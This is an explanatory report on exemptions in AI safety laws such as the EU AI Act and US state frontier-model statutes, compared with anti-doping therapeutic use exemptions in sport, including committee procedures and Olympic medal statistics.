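# Exemptions from AI Safety Rules and the Evidence from Medical Exemptions in Sport

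## What exemptions do AI safety rules contain, and who decides that they apply?

AI safety rules are laws and government policies that require people who build or use artificial intelligence to test it, document it, report accidents or take other steps to prevent harm. Most contain exemptions, which are provisions that free a person, product or activity from a rule that would otherwise apply. In AI law, exemptions usually benefit researchers, security services, small companies and developers who give their software away.

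In sport, an athlete who needs a banned drug to treat an illness can apply for a therapeutic use exemption (TUE). A panel of physicians, called the TUE committee, grants or refuses it, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the global rules, can review the decision. In AI, the company or agency that wants the exemption usually decides for itself that it qualifies.

### Why rules have exemptions, and how exemptions go wrong

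A rule that does good in the usual case can do harm in an unusual one. WADA bans insulin because athletes could misuse it, but an athlete with type 1 diabetes will die without it. AI safety rules can have a similar problem. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to keep people in charge of AI that affects rights or safety. Vought also notes that some automatic safety mechanisms must act at once to prevent harm, so waiting for a person's approval would be impractical. The memo lets an agency waive a safety practice if following it "would increase risks to safety or rights overall".

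Many AI exemptions have a different basis. California's legislature was concerned about cost when it passed its law on the most capable AI models. It wanted to track serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The EU excludes military AI partly for reasons of jurisdiction. The reasoning in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* starts from the treaty article that leaves national security to the member states.

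An exemption's purpose determines who ought to have it, so an exemption is improper when its holder does not meet that purpose, whether or not they broke its wording. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. One of their examples is Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. They expect AI companies to have similar motives. Some estimates put the cost of bringing a system into line with EU rules as high as €400,000, while fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so a firm can save money by escaping a rule but risks a large fine by openly breaking it. But they had found little documented avoision of the EU's AI law when they wrote, and much of their argument rests on precedents from other fields.

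The opposite error is a wrongful refusal, which denies an exemption to someone who meets its purpose. A panel makes this error when it turns down a diabetic athlete, and a regulator would make it by keeping a useful diagnostic tool out of hospitals during an epidemic because the paperwork was incomplete. Stricter tests tend to reduce improper exemptions but increase wrongful refusals. A reviewer needs better information about the case to reduce both errors at once.

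### Carve-outs, applications and self-judgment

A carve-out is an exemption for a whole category, written into the rule itself. For example, the bill that rewrote New York's law on the most capable models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state from the whole law to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

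A case-by-case exemption is one that someone must apply for and a reviewer must grant. The EU's AI Act normally requires a sensitive AI system to go through a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses it. Article 46, in the consolidated text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets a national regulator temporarily authorise a particular system before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as the protection of life and health. The regulator must be satisfied that the system meets the substantive requirements, so the exemption covers little more than the procedure. It must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which then have 15 days to object.

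With a self-judged exemption, the regulated party decides whether it qualifies, without prior approval. Recruitment is one of the sensitive areas in the AI Act, but a company whose software only sorts job applications by department could conclude that the software performs "a narrow procedural task" and is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(3).

The same provision can be both a carve-out and a self-judged exemption, because "carve-out" describes the form of the rule and "self-judged" describes who applies it to a particular case. After a legislature exempts a category, somebody still has to decide whether a given system belongs to it. If the law doesn't assign that decision to anyone, the party with the most to gain makes it. This matters more when outsiders can't easily check the decision. Anyone can look up whether a college is accredited, but it is much harder to tell whether a laboratory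 built a model for the sole purpose of scientific research, because that depends on the laboratory's intentions.

### How the EU AI Act works

The AI Act contains more of these exemptions than the American rules do, and they are hard to understand without knowing the act's basic structure. The act dates from 2024, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026.

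Most duties begin when an AI system or model is "placed on the market", which means made available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. "Putting into service" also triggers duties, so a company that builds a system for its own use is covered too. The provider, who develops the system or model and puts its name on it, has the main duties, while the deployer, who uses it, has lighter ones. In an example from the European Commission, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider and a bank that screens applicants with it is a deployer.

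The act adds no duties for most AI systems. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products that already need outside inspection, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others serve a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment, credit, policing and migration. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, complete a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database. These duties have not started yet. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products.

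Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers build into many products. Providers of these models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act classes the most capable models as systemic-risk models, and presumes that a model is one if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

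### The main exemptions

| Provision | What it waives | Who decides | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Art. 2(3): national security | The whole act, for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The supplier or user | No one |
| Art. 2(6): scientific research | The whole act, for systems and models made and put into service solely for scientific research and development | The developer | No one |
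| Art. 2(8): work before release | The whole act, for research, testing and development before market release or first use; real-world tests stay covered | The developer | No one |
| Art. 2(12): open-source systems | The whole act, unless the system is high-risk or falls under the act's bans or transparency rules | The provider | No one, though the release is public |
| Art. 53(2): open-source general-purpose models | Technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model; never for systemic-risk models | The provider | No one, though the release is public |
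| Art. 6(3): escape from the high-risk class | The high-risk duties, for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk | The provider, in a written assessment | The EU database; regulators can ask for the assessment |
| California SB 53: size limits | Everything for developers below 10²⁶ training operations; the heavier duties for those above it with revenue of $500 million or less | The developer | No one |
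| New York RAISE Act: size limits | The same pattern, with the same two limits | The developer | No one, but the state lists the large developers that have filed |
| US federal agency rules: national security systems | All of the 2025 memo's requirements, where AI is a component of such a system | The agency | No one, under the memo |

The exemptions in the table vary in breadth. Article 2(3) exempts a system from the whole act, but only in so far as its use is exclusively military, defence or national security. A contributor to Verfassungsblog doubts that anyone can cleanly separate national security from ordinary public security. Article 53(2) is much narrower. A company that publishes a general-purpose model under an open licence must still produce a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Releasing an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download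 and run, is not enough to qualify. The licence must also permit modification and redistribution, and information on the model's architecture and use must be public. Outsiders can check most of these conditions.

Article 6(3) comes with the most conditions. The system must pose no significant risk and fit one of four descriptions: a narrow procedural task, an improvement to work a person has already completed, the detection of patterns in past decisions, or preparation for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider must write down its reasoning before release and enter the system in the EU database, although entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section the public cannot see. The legal alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed deleting the registration requirement, and that Parliament and the member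 states restored it with simplified content. The preamble to the final text, European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

The size limits in the state laws work as exemptions, although they appear in the definitions. Both states define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. A smaller developer of a frontier model must still publish basic facts about each model it releases, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and report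 critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. However, the New York bill's main civil penalties apply to failures by large developers, so it is unclear what a smaller one risks if it fails to publish or report.

Outsiders will often struggle to verify either number. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year and must consider, among other factors, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. In New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement with a state office, which publishes a list of those that have filed. The list alone doesn't show whether a missing company is exempt or has failed to file.

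New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and under the bill it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that California has no equivalent to the act's exemption for universities. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

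Vought's memo to federal agencies excludes national security systems on the grounds that other policies already govern them. It refers agencies to the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI and its directive on autonomous weapons, among others. Agencies must test other high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a human review of decisions where appropriate. The memo encourages intelligence agencies to follow these practices but does not require them to.

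### Who has to ask

An athlete who wants an exemption must justify it to physicians, who can refuse. By contrast, under each of the nine provisions in the table, the party that benefits makes the initial decision on whether the exemption applies, and only Article 6(3) requires it to tell a regulator that it has done so. A regulator may disagree later if it finds the case.

When nobody reviews claims to an exemption, none can be wrongly refused, so most mistakes are improper exemptions. A cautious company may also comply with a rule it could have escaped. Where the law doesn't require companies to give notice that they are claiming an exemption, there is no record from which to count the improper ones. Sport's system produces both wrongful refusals and improper exemptions, but it leaves a file of applications and decisions that can be examined later.

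AI law sometimes requires an application for an exemption, mostly where a government wants to use the technology itself. Police in the EU need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority each time they use live facial recognition to identify people in public. In an emergency they may start without it but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the results. This resembles a retroactive exemption in sport, which is granted after the athlete has used the drug.

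In US agencies, the Chief AI Officer grants waivers and must justify each one in writing, renew it every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary where the law permits. These waivers require more paperwork than most AI exemptions, but the officer who grants them works for the agency seeking them.

For private companies, the closest equivalent to a TUE application is probably the procedure in Article 52 of the AI Act. A provider whose model passes the 10²⁵ threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The provider must supply the evidence. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

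## How does sport decide who may use a banned drug?

During the 1980s the International Olympic Committee (IOC) banned several classes of commonly prescribed drugs, so some athletes could no longer compete while treating a serious illness. An IOC advisory committee drew up principles for medical exemptions in 1991, and the IOC's Medical Commission gave them qualified support from the 1992 Barcelona Games onwards. The commission feared that athletes would abuse the exemptions. According to Fitch's *Therapeutic use exemptions (TUEs) at the Olympic Games 1992-2012* (2013), they therefore received minimal publicity and stayed out of the Olympic movement's Medical Code for eight years. The lack of publicity may have limited abuse, but athletes with a good case who had never heard of the exemption went without it, just as they would have if a panel had wrongly refused them.

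WADA, founded in 1999, adopted the IOC's principles, gave the TUE its name and publicised it. Since 2005 a mandatory international standard has governed how sports bodies handle applications. The version now in force dates from 2023. Its replacement, WADA's *International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions* (2025), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### One application, from diagnosis to renewal

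Ana is a fictional rower who competes in her country's national championships. In March 2027 a psychiatrist diagnoses her with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and prescribes methylphenidate, a stimulant that athletes may not use in competition. She needs an exemption to race while taking it.

Where an athlete applies for an exemption depends on the level at which they compete. Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), athletes below international level apply to their national anti-doping organisation, which runs drug testing in their country. International-level athletes apply to the international federation that governs their sport, and the organisers of a major event such as the Olympics may run a separate process for that event. An athlete may apply to only one body for a given drug and condition, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient panel.

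Ana should apply at least 30 days before her next race, because her drug is banned only in competition. Her psychiatrist signs the form, and Ana attaches a full medical history with the results of all relevant examinations and tests. Where possible, she includes records from the doctor who first made the diagnosis. If the file is incomplete, the organisation returns it to her. It can also ask for further tests, which Ana must pay for.

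The TUE committee can then grant the exemption only if Ana shows that each of four criteria is more likely than not to hold:

1. She has a diagnosed medical condition, supported by relevant clinical evidence.
2. The drug is an indicated treatment for that condition, and there is no reasonable permitted alternative.
3. The drug will not improve her performance beyond what a return to her normal state of health would bring.
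4. Her need for the drug does not result, even partly, from earlier use of a banned substance without an exemption.

Ana's diagnosis should satisfy the first criterion if her psychiatrist has documented it well. The second is harder to meet, because doctors also treat ADHD with non-stimulant drugs that sport permits. She does not necessarily have to try those drugs unsuccessfully first, because her psychiatrist can instead cite clinical guidelines, side effects, or which drugs doctors in her country can obtain.

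To apply the third criterion, the committee has to work out each athlete's normal state of health, which WADA defines as the state she would be in without the condition. No laboratory test can settle this. If a runner develops an illness at 25, the committee can use earlier results for comparison. Ana has probably had ADHD since childhood, so she has no rowing results from before it.

The fourth criterion is aimed at people such as a former steroid user who asks for testosterone because their body no longer makes enough. The committee leaves it to the psychiatrist to decide whether the drug is the safest or best treatment for the patient.

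The committee considering Ana's case should include at least three physicians with experience of treating athletes and a sound knowledge of sports medicine, and a physician must chair it. The members try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by majority. They must all have signed a declaration covering conflicts of interest and confidentiality, but the declaration is a fairly weak guarantee of independence. An international federation appoints the committee that judges its own star athletes, and it has an obvious interest in seeing them compete.

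The organisation should usually decide within 21 days of receiving a complete application. If Ana hears nothing within a reasonable time, that counts as a refusal under the code, and she can appeal. The organisation must give clear reasons for a refusal. It must also enter every decision in ADAMS, a WADA database, within 21 days. If it grants the exemption, it must upload the clinical evidence too, so that WADA can check the case without asking for the file.

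Suppose the committee grants Ana a two-year exemption for up to a stated daily dose. If her psychiatrist later wants to exceed that dose, she must contact the organisation, which decides whether she needs a new exemption. An athlete who uses a drug outside the terms of her exemption can still face a doping charge. In 2028 Ana joins the international team, and her federation must recognise the exemption automatically unless WADA has let the federation opt out. The exemption expires in 2029, so Ana has to apply again well before then, and her new application must meet the same four criteria.

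An athlete whose exemption predates 2027 can keep using it until it expires, according to Global Sports Advocates, a law firm that represents athletes. The new standard will generally apply when the athlete renews.

### Review and appeal

If the national committee refuses her, Ana can appeal to a national appeal body. At international level, the first step is a review by WADA. WADA must review a federation's refusal to recognise a national exemption if the athlete or her national organisation refers it within 21 days. It must also review a federation's decision to grant an exemption if the athlete's national organisation objects within the same period. It may review any other decision at any time, on request or on its own initiative.

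A separate WADA committee applies the same four criteria in these reviews. WADA must reverse any grant or refusal that does not comply with them and must let the others stand. The athlete and her national organisation can then appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears international sports disputes. The federation can appeal only if WADA has reversed a decision.

Ana's rivals cannot appeal, even though an improper exemption would harm them. Because medical files are confidential, they would seldom know there was anything to contest. An athlete has every reason to challenge a wrongful refusal, but correcting an improper exemption depends on officials at WADA or another anti-doping body choosing to look into it.

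### What changes in 2027

| | 2023 standard | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | The athlete needs the drug to treat a diagnosed condition | The athlete has a diagnosed condition |
| Late application for lack of time | Circumstances prevented an application, or its consideration, before the doping test | Circumstances prevented the athlete from obtaining an exemption before use |
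| Use that met the medical criteria, but with no exemption | Ordinary ban, often two or four years | Two-month ban |
| Maximum length | None | Ten years |
| Recognition by federations | On request, unless the federation chose to make it automatic | Automatic, unless WADA grants the federation an exception |
| Early withdrawal | If the athlete breaks a condition | Also if the criteria no longer hold |

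The first criterion has become easier to meet over several revisions. *Anti-doping Policy, Therapeutic Use Exemption and Medication Use in Athletes with Asthma*, a review, reports that in 2019 an athlete had to show that she would suffer significant harm to her health without the drug. By 2023 she only had to show that she needed it, and from 2027 a well-supported diagnosis will be enough. The latest change probably matters less than it seems to, because the second criterion still requires that the drug be an indicated treatment and that there be no reasonable permitted alternative.

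WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process* explains that the drafters removed the test of alternatives from their first draft and restored it in the second after strong feedback. Most anti-doping organisations agreed that doctors do not usually consider whether sport permits a treatment, but the drafters thought the test could still help committees in some situations. Global Sports Advocates expects the new standard to put less emphasis on alternatives. The final wording supports that expectation only modestly. The test remains, but the official comment on it no longer requires the physician to explain why the chosen treatment was the most appropriate.

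Automatic recognition will spare athletes from proving the same case twice, but it also removes a check on national committees. Under the 2023 standard, a federation could examine a national committee's decision before an athlete relied on it at a world championship. From 2027, a federation without an exception cannot reopen a properly reported decision, so a lenient committee's error will stand unless WADA catches it.

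### Exemptions after the fact

An athlete who has already used a banned drug can apply for a retroactive exemption on any of five grounds:

- She needed emergency or urgent treatment.
- Lack of time or opportunity, or exceptional circumstances, meant that she could not obtain an exemption before using the drug.
- Her national organisation gives priority to other sports and did not let her apply, or require her to apply, in advance.
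- She competes below national level.
- She used the drug out of competition, for medical reasons, and the ban on it covers only competition.

These grounds only allow her to apply, and the TUE committee must still find that she meets all four medical criteria. The anti-doping organisation, not the committee, decides whether one of the five grounds exists. It must consult a committee member about an emergency claim, but it can choose whether to take expert advice on the other four grounds.

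The new wording of the second ground will help some athletes whose claims would have failed before. Under the 2023 text, the obstacle had to prevent an application, or a decision on it, before the doping test. A runner who started treatment urgently but could have applied in the three weeks before her test had a weak claim. From 2027 the relevant moment is when she used the drug, so those three weeks should no longer count against her. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* describes the change as less restrictive and "more Athlete centered".

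In exceptional cases, an organisation can also grant a retroactive exemption to an athlete who does not meet the four criteria, if a refusal would be "manifestly unfair". It can consider her experience, the anti-doping education she has had, whether she declared the drug when she gave her sample, and whether an earlier exemption had just expired. Nobody can appeal against the decision, and for national- and international-level athletes WADA must approve the exemption before it is granted.

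Retroactive exemptions are the weak point of the system because the athlete applies after using the drug. She may already have competed on it and failed a test, in which case a refusal can mean a long ban. This gives her and her doctor a much stronger reason to exaggerate than if she had applied in advance. The committee also has worse evidence. If Ana applies before she starts methylphenidate, the committee can ask for another assessment of her untreated condition, but after the race it has to reconstruct her condition from records, some of which her own doctor may have written after the test. It also can't prevent any advantage she has already gained.

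Sport needs retroactive exemptions because a rower with a severe allergic reaction cannot wait 21 days for a committee, and anti-doping organisations do not have the resources to vet every amateur in advance. WADA restricts these exemptions in two ways. They do not cover future use, and if WADA later reverses one, the reversal also applies to past use, so the athlete again faces a doping case. When WADA reverses an exemption that an athlete obtained in advance, her earlier results stand.

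The new two-month ban is for athletes who had a genuine medical case but neither an exemption nor a valid reason for applying late. Suppose that Ana forgot to apply and then failed a test. Under the code's new Article 10.2.4.1, she would serve two months, with no reduction for a lack of fault or an early admission, if she could prove that her use met the criteria at the time. She would not have to prove that there was no permitted alternative. The short ban gives organisations less reason to stretch the grounds for a retroactive exemption out of sympathy. It also makes skipping the application less risky, although a two-month ban at the wrong time of year could make an athlete miss the Olympics.

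### The record of the committees

In April 2014 the British cyclist Chris Froome had a chest infection at the Tour de Romandie, a stage race in Switzerland that he went on to win. His team doctor applied for a therapeutic use exemption (TUE) to give him 40 mg a day of prednisolone, an anti-inflammatory steroid. The newspaper *Le Journal du Dimanche* reported that Mario Zorzoli, a doctor and scientific adviser at cycling's governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), approved the request without taking it to a TUE committee.

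IOL's *UCI to review special exemptions* pointed out that the UCI's regulations already provided for a committee of at least three physicians to consider requests. In its defence, the UCI (2014) said that the exemption had followed "the usual procedure". But it also argued that Zorzoli could act alone in exceptional circumstances because the committee had given him permission, and the two claims are hard to reconcile.

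WADA said it was satisfied that the UCI had followed the international standard and declined to review the case, according to Cyclingnews' *WADA support Chris Froome TUE decision*. It may have been less comfortable in private. Cyclingnews' *WADA angry with UCI over flawed TUE approval process* reported the French newspaper's claim that WADA's director general was worried about how Froome had obtained the exemption. In June the UCI announced that all decisions would go through its committee from then on, and that completely revised rules would follow in January 2015. Cyclingnews' *All TUE requests will now pass through a committee, says UCI* (2014) quotes the UCI's president, Brian Cookson, saying that "nobody got exceptional treatment".

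The UCI said that any rider with comparable medical evidence would have received the same permission. That may be true, and these accounts don't show that three doctors would have refused Froome. They do show that one official could approve an exemption for one of the sport's biggest stars without breaking WADA's rules. The standard then in force stated only that a committee "should" include three physicians. The 2027 standard uses the same word and defines it as a recommendation.

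The number of exemptions in cycling fell from 97 in 2010 to 10 in 2018 and 9 in 2019, according to The Inner Ring's *UCI 2020 Financial Report and Accounts* (2020). The compulsory panel may not explain the fall, because much of it could have come before 2014, and we cannot tell from these three figures when it happened. The number also depends on which drugs are banned. Fitch notes that changes to the banned list have made exemptions necessary for drugs that athletes could use freely 20 years earlier. Removing drugs from the list would reduce the number even if no committee became stricter.

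The International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs anti-doping programmes for many federations, now evaluates cycling's applications for exemptions. It convenes a different panel for each application, chosen for its knowledge of the diagnosis, the drug and its likely effect on performance. The ITA aims to decide within 48 hours and reports that it processes the vast majority of applications in less than a week. If so, urgency is not a very good reason for leaving a decision to one doctor, especially as a rider who cannot wait can start treatment and apply afterwards.

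The number of doctors on a panel affects how often it decides wrongly. Suppose each doctor, judging alone, wrongly approves 10% of bad applications and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones. If three doctors vote independently and the majority decides, both error rates fall to 2.8%. If all three must approve, the panel wrongly approves only 0.1% of bad applications but wrongly refuses 27% of good ones. Real doctors read the same file and talk to each other, so their errors are not independent and the gains would be smaller.

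In Britain, three doctors review each application for a therapeutic use exemption (TUE) and must all agree to approve it, according to UK Anti-Doping's *What happens after your TUE application has been submitted*. An athlete who is refused can appeal to three other members of the committee. This second panel should approve some good applications that the first panel turned down.

Published refusal rates are fairly low. The Dutch anti-doping organisation, Dopingautoriteit, granted 118 exemptions in 2019 and refused 15 applications, or 11.3%, according to its *Therapeutic use exemptions*. The five earlier rates it lists range from 4.6% to 8.7%. It attributes the 2019 refusals mainly to athletes resubmitting their applications, which then stayed in the "not granted" column for longer, so the rate of final refusals was probably lower.

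Professional baseball in North America runs its own scheme outside WADA's system. Major League Baseball's *Therapeutic Use Exemption Summary Statistics for 2006 and 2007* shows 35 exemptions and no refusals in 2006, then 111 exemptions and 13 refusals in 2007. The refusal rate rose from zero to about 10%, while the number of players subject to testing hardly changed.

More data is becoming available. The ITA handled about 650 applications in 2023 and about 850 in 2025, and it attributes the increase to more federations handing over their programmes (ITA, 2026). Its public dashboard includes the number rejected. In Britain, UKAD's *Annex 1 to FOI Request 201* (2019) provided statistics on applications from 2014 to 2017 after a freedom of information request.

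Even a full set of refusal rates would not show whether committees decide well. A committee might refuse few applications because it is lenient, or because doctors advise athletes with weak cases not to apply. Organisations also return incomplete applications, and some athletes may then give up without being counted as refused.

WADA's power of review offers a better test, because its physicians can judge the same evidence a second time. If WADA rechecked a random sample of grants and refusals, the share of each it reversed would give a reasonable estimate of how often exemptions are wrongly granted or wrongly refused. There are many cases to sample. The Sports Integrity Initiative reported that organisations entered 1,330 exemptions in ADAMS in 2015, 30% more than the year before. A count of the reversals WADA already makes would be much less informative, since it mostly reviews cases that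 somebody has disputed or that its own staff have picked out.

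## Who receives medical exemptions, and do they win more?

If athletes often obtained exemptions to gain an edge, those with exemptions should win more than their share of medals. Vernec and Healy (2020), in *Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games*, checked this for the five Games from 2010 to 2018. Athletes with an exemption made up less than 1% of entries in individual events and won medals at about the same rate as everyone else. This suggests that any problem is limited, but the study was too small to rule out a fairly large advantage.

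### Medals at five Olympic Games

Vernec and Healy matched the IOC's results against the exemptions in ADAMS, WADA's database. They counted one entry for each athlete in each event, so a swimmer in three races had three entries. They left out relays, team sports and equestrian events. They counted an exemption if it was valid at any time between the opening and closing of the Games.

| | Entries | Medals | Share of entries that won a medal |
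|---|---|---|---|
| With an exemption | 181 | 21 | 11.6% |
| Without an exemption | 19,958 | 2,041 | 10.2% |
| All | 20,139 | 2,062 | 10.2% |

Entries with an exemption were 13% more likely to win a medal (11.6% against 10.2%, a ratio of 1.13 using the unrounded rates). At the other athletes' rate, the 181 entries would have won 18 or 19 medals, a difference of only two or three medals in nine years.

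Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.73 to 1.65. At the bottom of that range, athletes with exemptions would be 27% less likely to win than others.

Part of the difference may also come from national wealth. Wealthy countries win more medals because they have better coaches and facilities, and their athletes are more likely to see a specialist who diagnoses an illness. Athletes with exemptions would then win more medals even if the drugs did nothing for performance. Vernec and Healy therefore grouped countries by the number of athletes they sent to the five Games and compared athletes from similar countries. The ratio fell to 1.07, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.56. When they grouped countries by national income instead, it was 1.10.

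### An advantage the study could have missed

Vernec and Healy advise sports physicians that "there is no unfair advantage" for athletes with a diagnosed condition who take a banned drug. Their data don't support a statement that firm. Their unadjusted confidence interval includes a ratio of 1.65, which, if true, would raise an athlete's chance of a medal from about one in ten to one in six.

They calculate that the study had 84% power to detect a ratio of 1.75. If exemptions had made athletes 75% more likely to win, a study of this size would have missed the effect about one time in six. A rough calculation from the same counts suggests that it would miss a smaller effect, a true ratio of 1.2, at least four times in five.

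An average can also hide abuse by a minority. Suppose that one exemption in five was improper and doubled its holder's chance of a medal, while the other four had no effect. The overall ratio would be 1.2, which the study would probably not have detected.

The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats entries as independent. About a fifth of the athletes competed in more than one event, and one outstanding skier with an exemption could account for several of the 21 medals. Vernec and Healy tried a model that allowed for repeat entries, but it didn't work because too many athletes had competed only once.

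If an athlete's exemption for steroids in training expired the day before the opening ceremony, the study counts her as having no exemption, although the drug may have helped her prepare. Some exemptions may also be missing from ADAMS.

Illness could also hide an advantage from a drug. An athlete with a chronic condition might normally win less often than a healthy rival, even with good treatment. If her drug did more than restore her health, it might only raise her chance of winning to the average, and the ratio would be 1. The right comparison would be with athletes who have the same illness but no exemption, but Vernec and Healy had no way to identify them.

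Even a perfectly measured ratio wouldn't show how many exemptions were improper, because a skier with severe asthma can meet all four of WADA's criteria and win gold, and one with an exaggerated diagnosis can finish thirtieth. Judging whether an exemption was deserved requires reviewing the medical file, which this study did not do.

Both authors work for WADA, Vernec as its medical director, and WADA has an interest in showing that the system it oversees is clean. The underlying data are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the matching, but they can check the main ratio from the counts in the paper.

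The most solid result is probably the upper limit on how many medals improper exemptions could have affected. Athletes with exemptions won 21 of the 2,062 medals in individual events, so even if every one of those exemptions had been improper, they would have affected about 1% of the medals. That limit covers only exemptions that were recorded in ADAMS and valid during the Games.

### Which athletes have exemptions

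A later study counted people instead of entries and included team sports. *Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games and Paralympic Games* (2024), by Vernec, Healy and two colleagues, covered the Summer and Winter Games from Rio 2016 to Beijing 2022. Of 28,583 Olympians, 0.90% (about 257) had an exemption. Of 9,852 Paralympians, 2.76% (about 272) had one.

The higher Paralympic rate is to be expected if exemptions follow medical need, because many Paralympians have conditions that require long-term treatment. The most common class of exempted drugs at the Rio Paralympics was diuretics, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and which are banned in sport because they can mask other drugs. At the Rio Olympics, it was glucocorticoids, a group of anti-inflammatory steroids.

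The Olympic figure is close to the earlier one, but the two are only partly independent because both studies include Rio and the 2018 Winter Games. Three of the four authors work for WADA and the fourth belongs to one of its working groups, according to their summary on the BJSM Blog (2025). The summary also describes research on how common exemptions are as crucial "to disprove these misunderstandings", referring to the belief that athletes abuse the system. A low count alone can't disprove that belief, because it limits how many athletes could be abusing exemptions but doesn't show how many are.

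Athletes from countries with larger teams have exemptions more often. In the 2020 study, 1.1% of entries from countries that sent more than 250 competitors over the five Games had an exemption, compared with 0.4% for countries that sent between 50 and 250 and 0.3% for those that sent fewer than 50. Athletes from the smallest teams had exemptions about a third as often as those from the largest, but this estimate is based on only four entries with exemptions, and its confidence interval runs from a tenth to about three quarters. The comparison between the middle group and the largest teams is based on more cases.

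Among the countries with large teams, Austria had the highest rate, at 3.6% of entries, followed by Denmark at 3.3% and Norway at 3.0%. Switzerland and Slovenia were at about 2.5%, and the United States and New Zealand at 1.7%.

Beta-2 agonists, which asthma patients inhale to open their airways, accounted for 43% of the exemptions. Glucocorticoids accounted for 22% and stimulants, mostly for ADHD, for 12%. None of the exemptions was for testosterone, anabolic steroids or drugs that stimulate the production of red blood cells.

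Skiing had 77 of the 181 entries with exemptions, more than any other sport. The exemption rate at the Winter Games fell from 1.7% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2018, probably in part because WADA removed some inhaled asthma drugs from the banned list in 2010 and 2012.

### Doctors, cold air or tactics

Athletes need a diagnosis to apply for a medical exemption, and those on teams with their own specialists can more easily get diagnosed and put together the medical file. A runner with undiagnosed asthma never applies, so committees' refusal rates don't include her.

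The size of this effect depends on which countries have the right exemption rate, which can't be determined from the counts alone. If athletes from the small and medium-sized teams had received exemptions as often as those from the large teams, they would have had about 53 instead of 21. If instead the medium-sized teams' rate is right, the large teams had about 90 too many.

Climate and training explain some of the pattern. Endurance athletes breathe hard for hours, and cold, dry air damages their airways. About half of the exemptions for beta-2 agonists were in winter endurance events, including all 13 in biathlon. Swimmers had another ten, and Vernec and Healy suggest that chemicals in the air above indoor pools may be responsible. This explanation fits Austria and Norway well, but not Denmark, which sends few athletes to the Winter Games.

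Asthma can also produce a misleading link between exemptions and medals. Vernec and Healy cite a study by McKenzie and Fitch, in which athletes with exemptions for inhaled beta-2 agonists were more likely to win medals at the Games from 2002 to 2010. One possible reason is that hard training both damages the airways and improves performance. The athletes who trained hardest would then be the most likely to need inhalers and to win medals, even if the inhalers gave them no advantage.

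The third possibility is strategic use, in which an athlete seeks a diagnosis because she wants the drug. This could also produce the gap between rich and poor countries, because a well-funded team can afford doctors who know what a committee needs to see. Some details suggest that it isn't the main explanation. Nine entries in shooting had exemptions, but none was for beta blockers, heart drugs that steady the hands and would help a shooter more than almost any other drug on the list. There were also no exemptions for beta-2 agonists in the marathon, although many of the best marathon runners come from countries where exemptions are rare.

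The absence of the most powerful drugs is weaker evidence than it looks. Committees probably examine a request for testosterone more closely than one for an inhaler, so athletes who want to cheat may not ask for testosterone. They would do better to choose a drug with a common medical use and a diagnosis that is hard to disprove, such as ADHD, which no blood test can confirm and whose standard treatment is a stimulant.

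### Attention deficit disorder in baseball

Major League Baseball banned amphetamines in 2006. The number of players with exemptions for ADHD drugs rose from 28 that year to 103 in 2007, according to Reason's *Dodging Baseball's Speed Limits*. A congressman presented these numbers to the league's commissioner and the head of the players' union at a hearing, but neither could explain the increase, as *In MLB's steroid probe, Tierney slams 'speed' on the base paths* reported.

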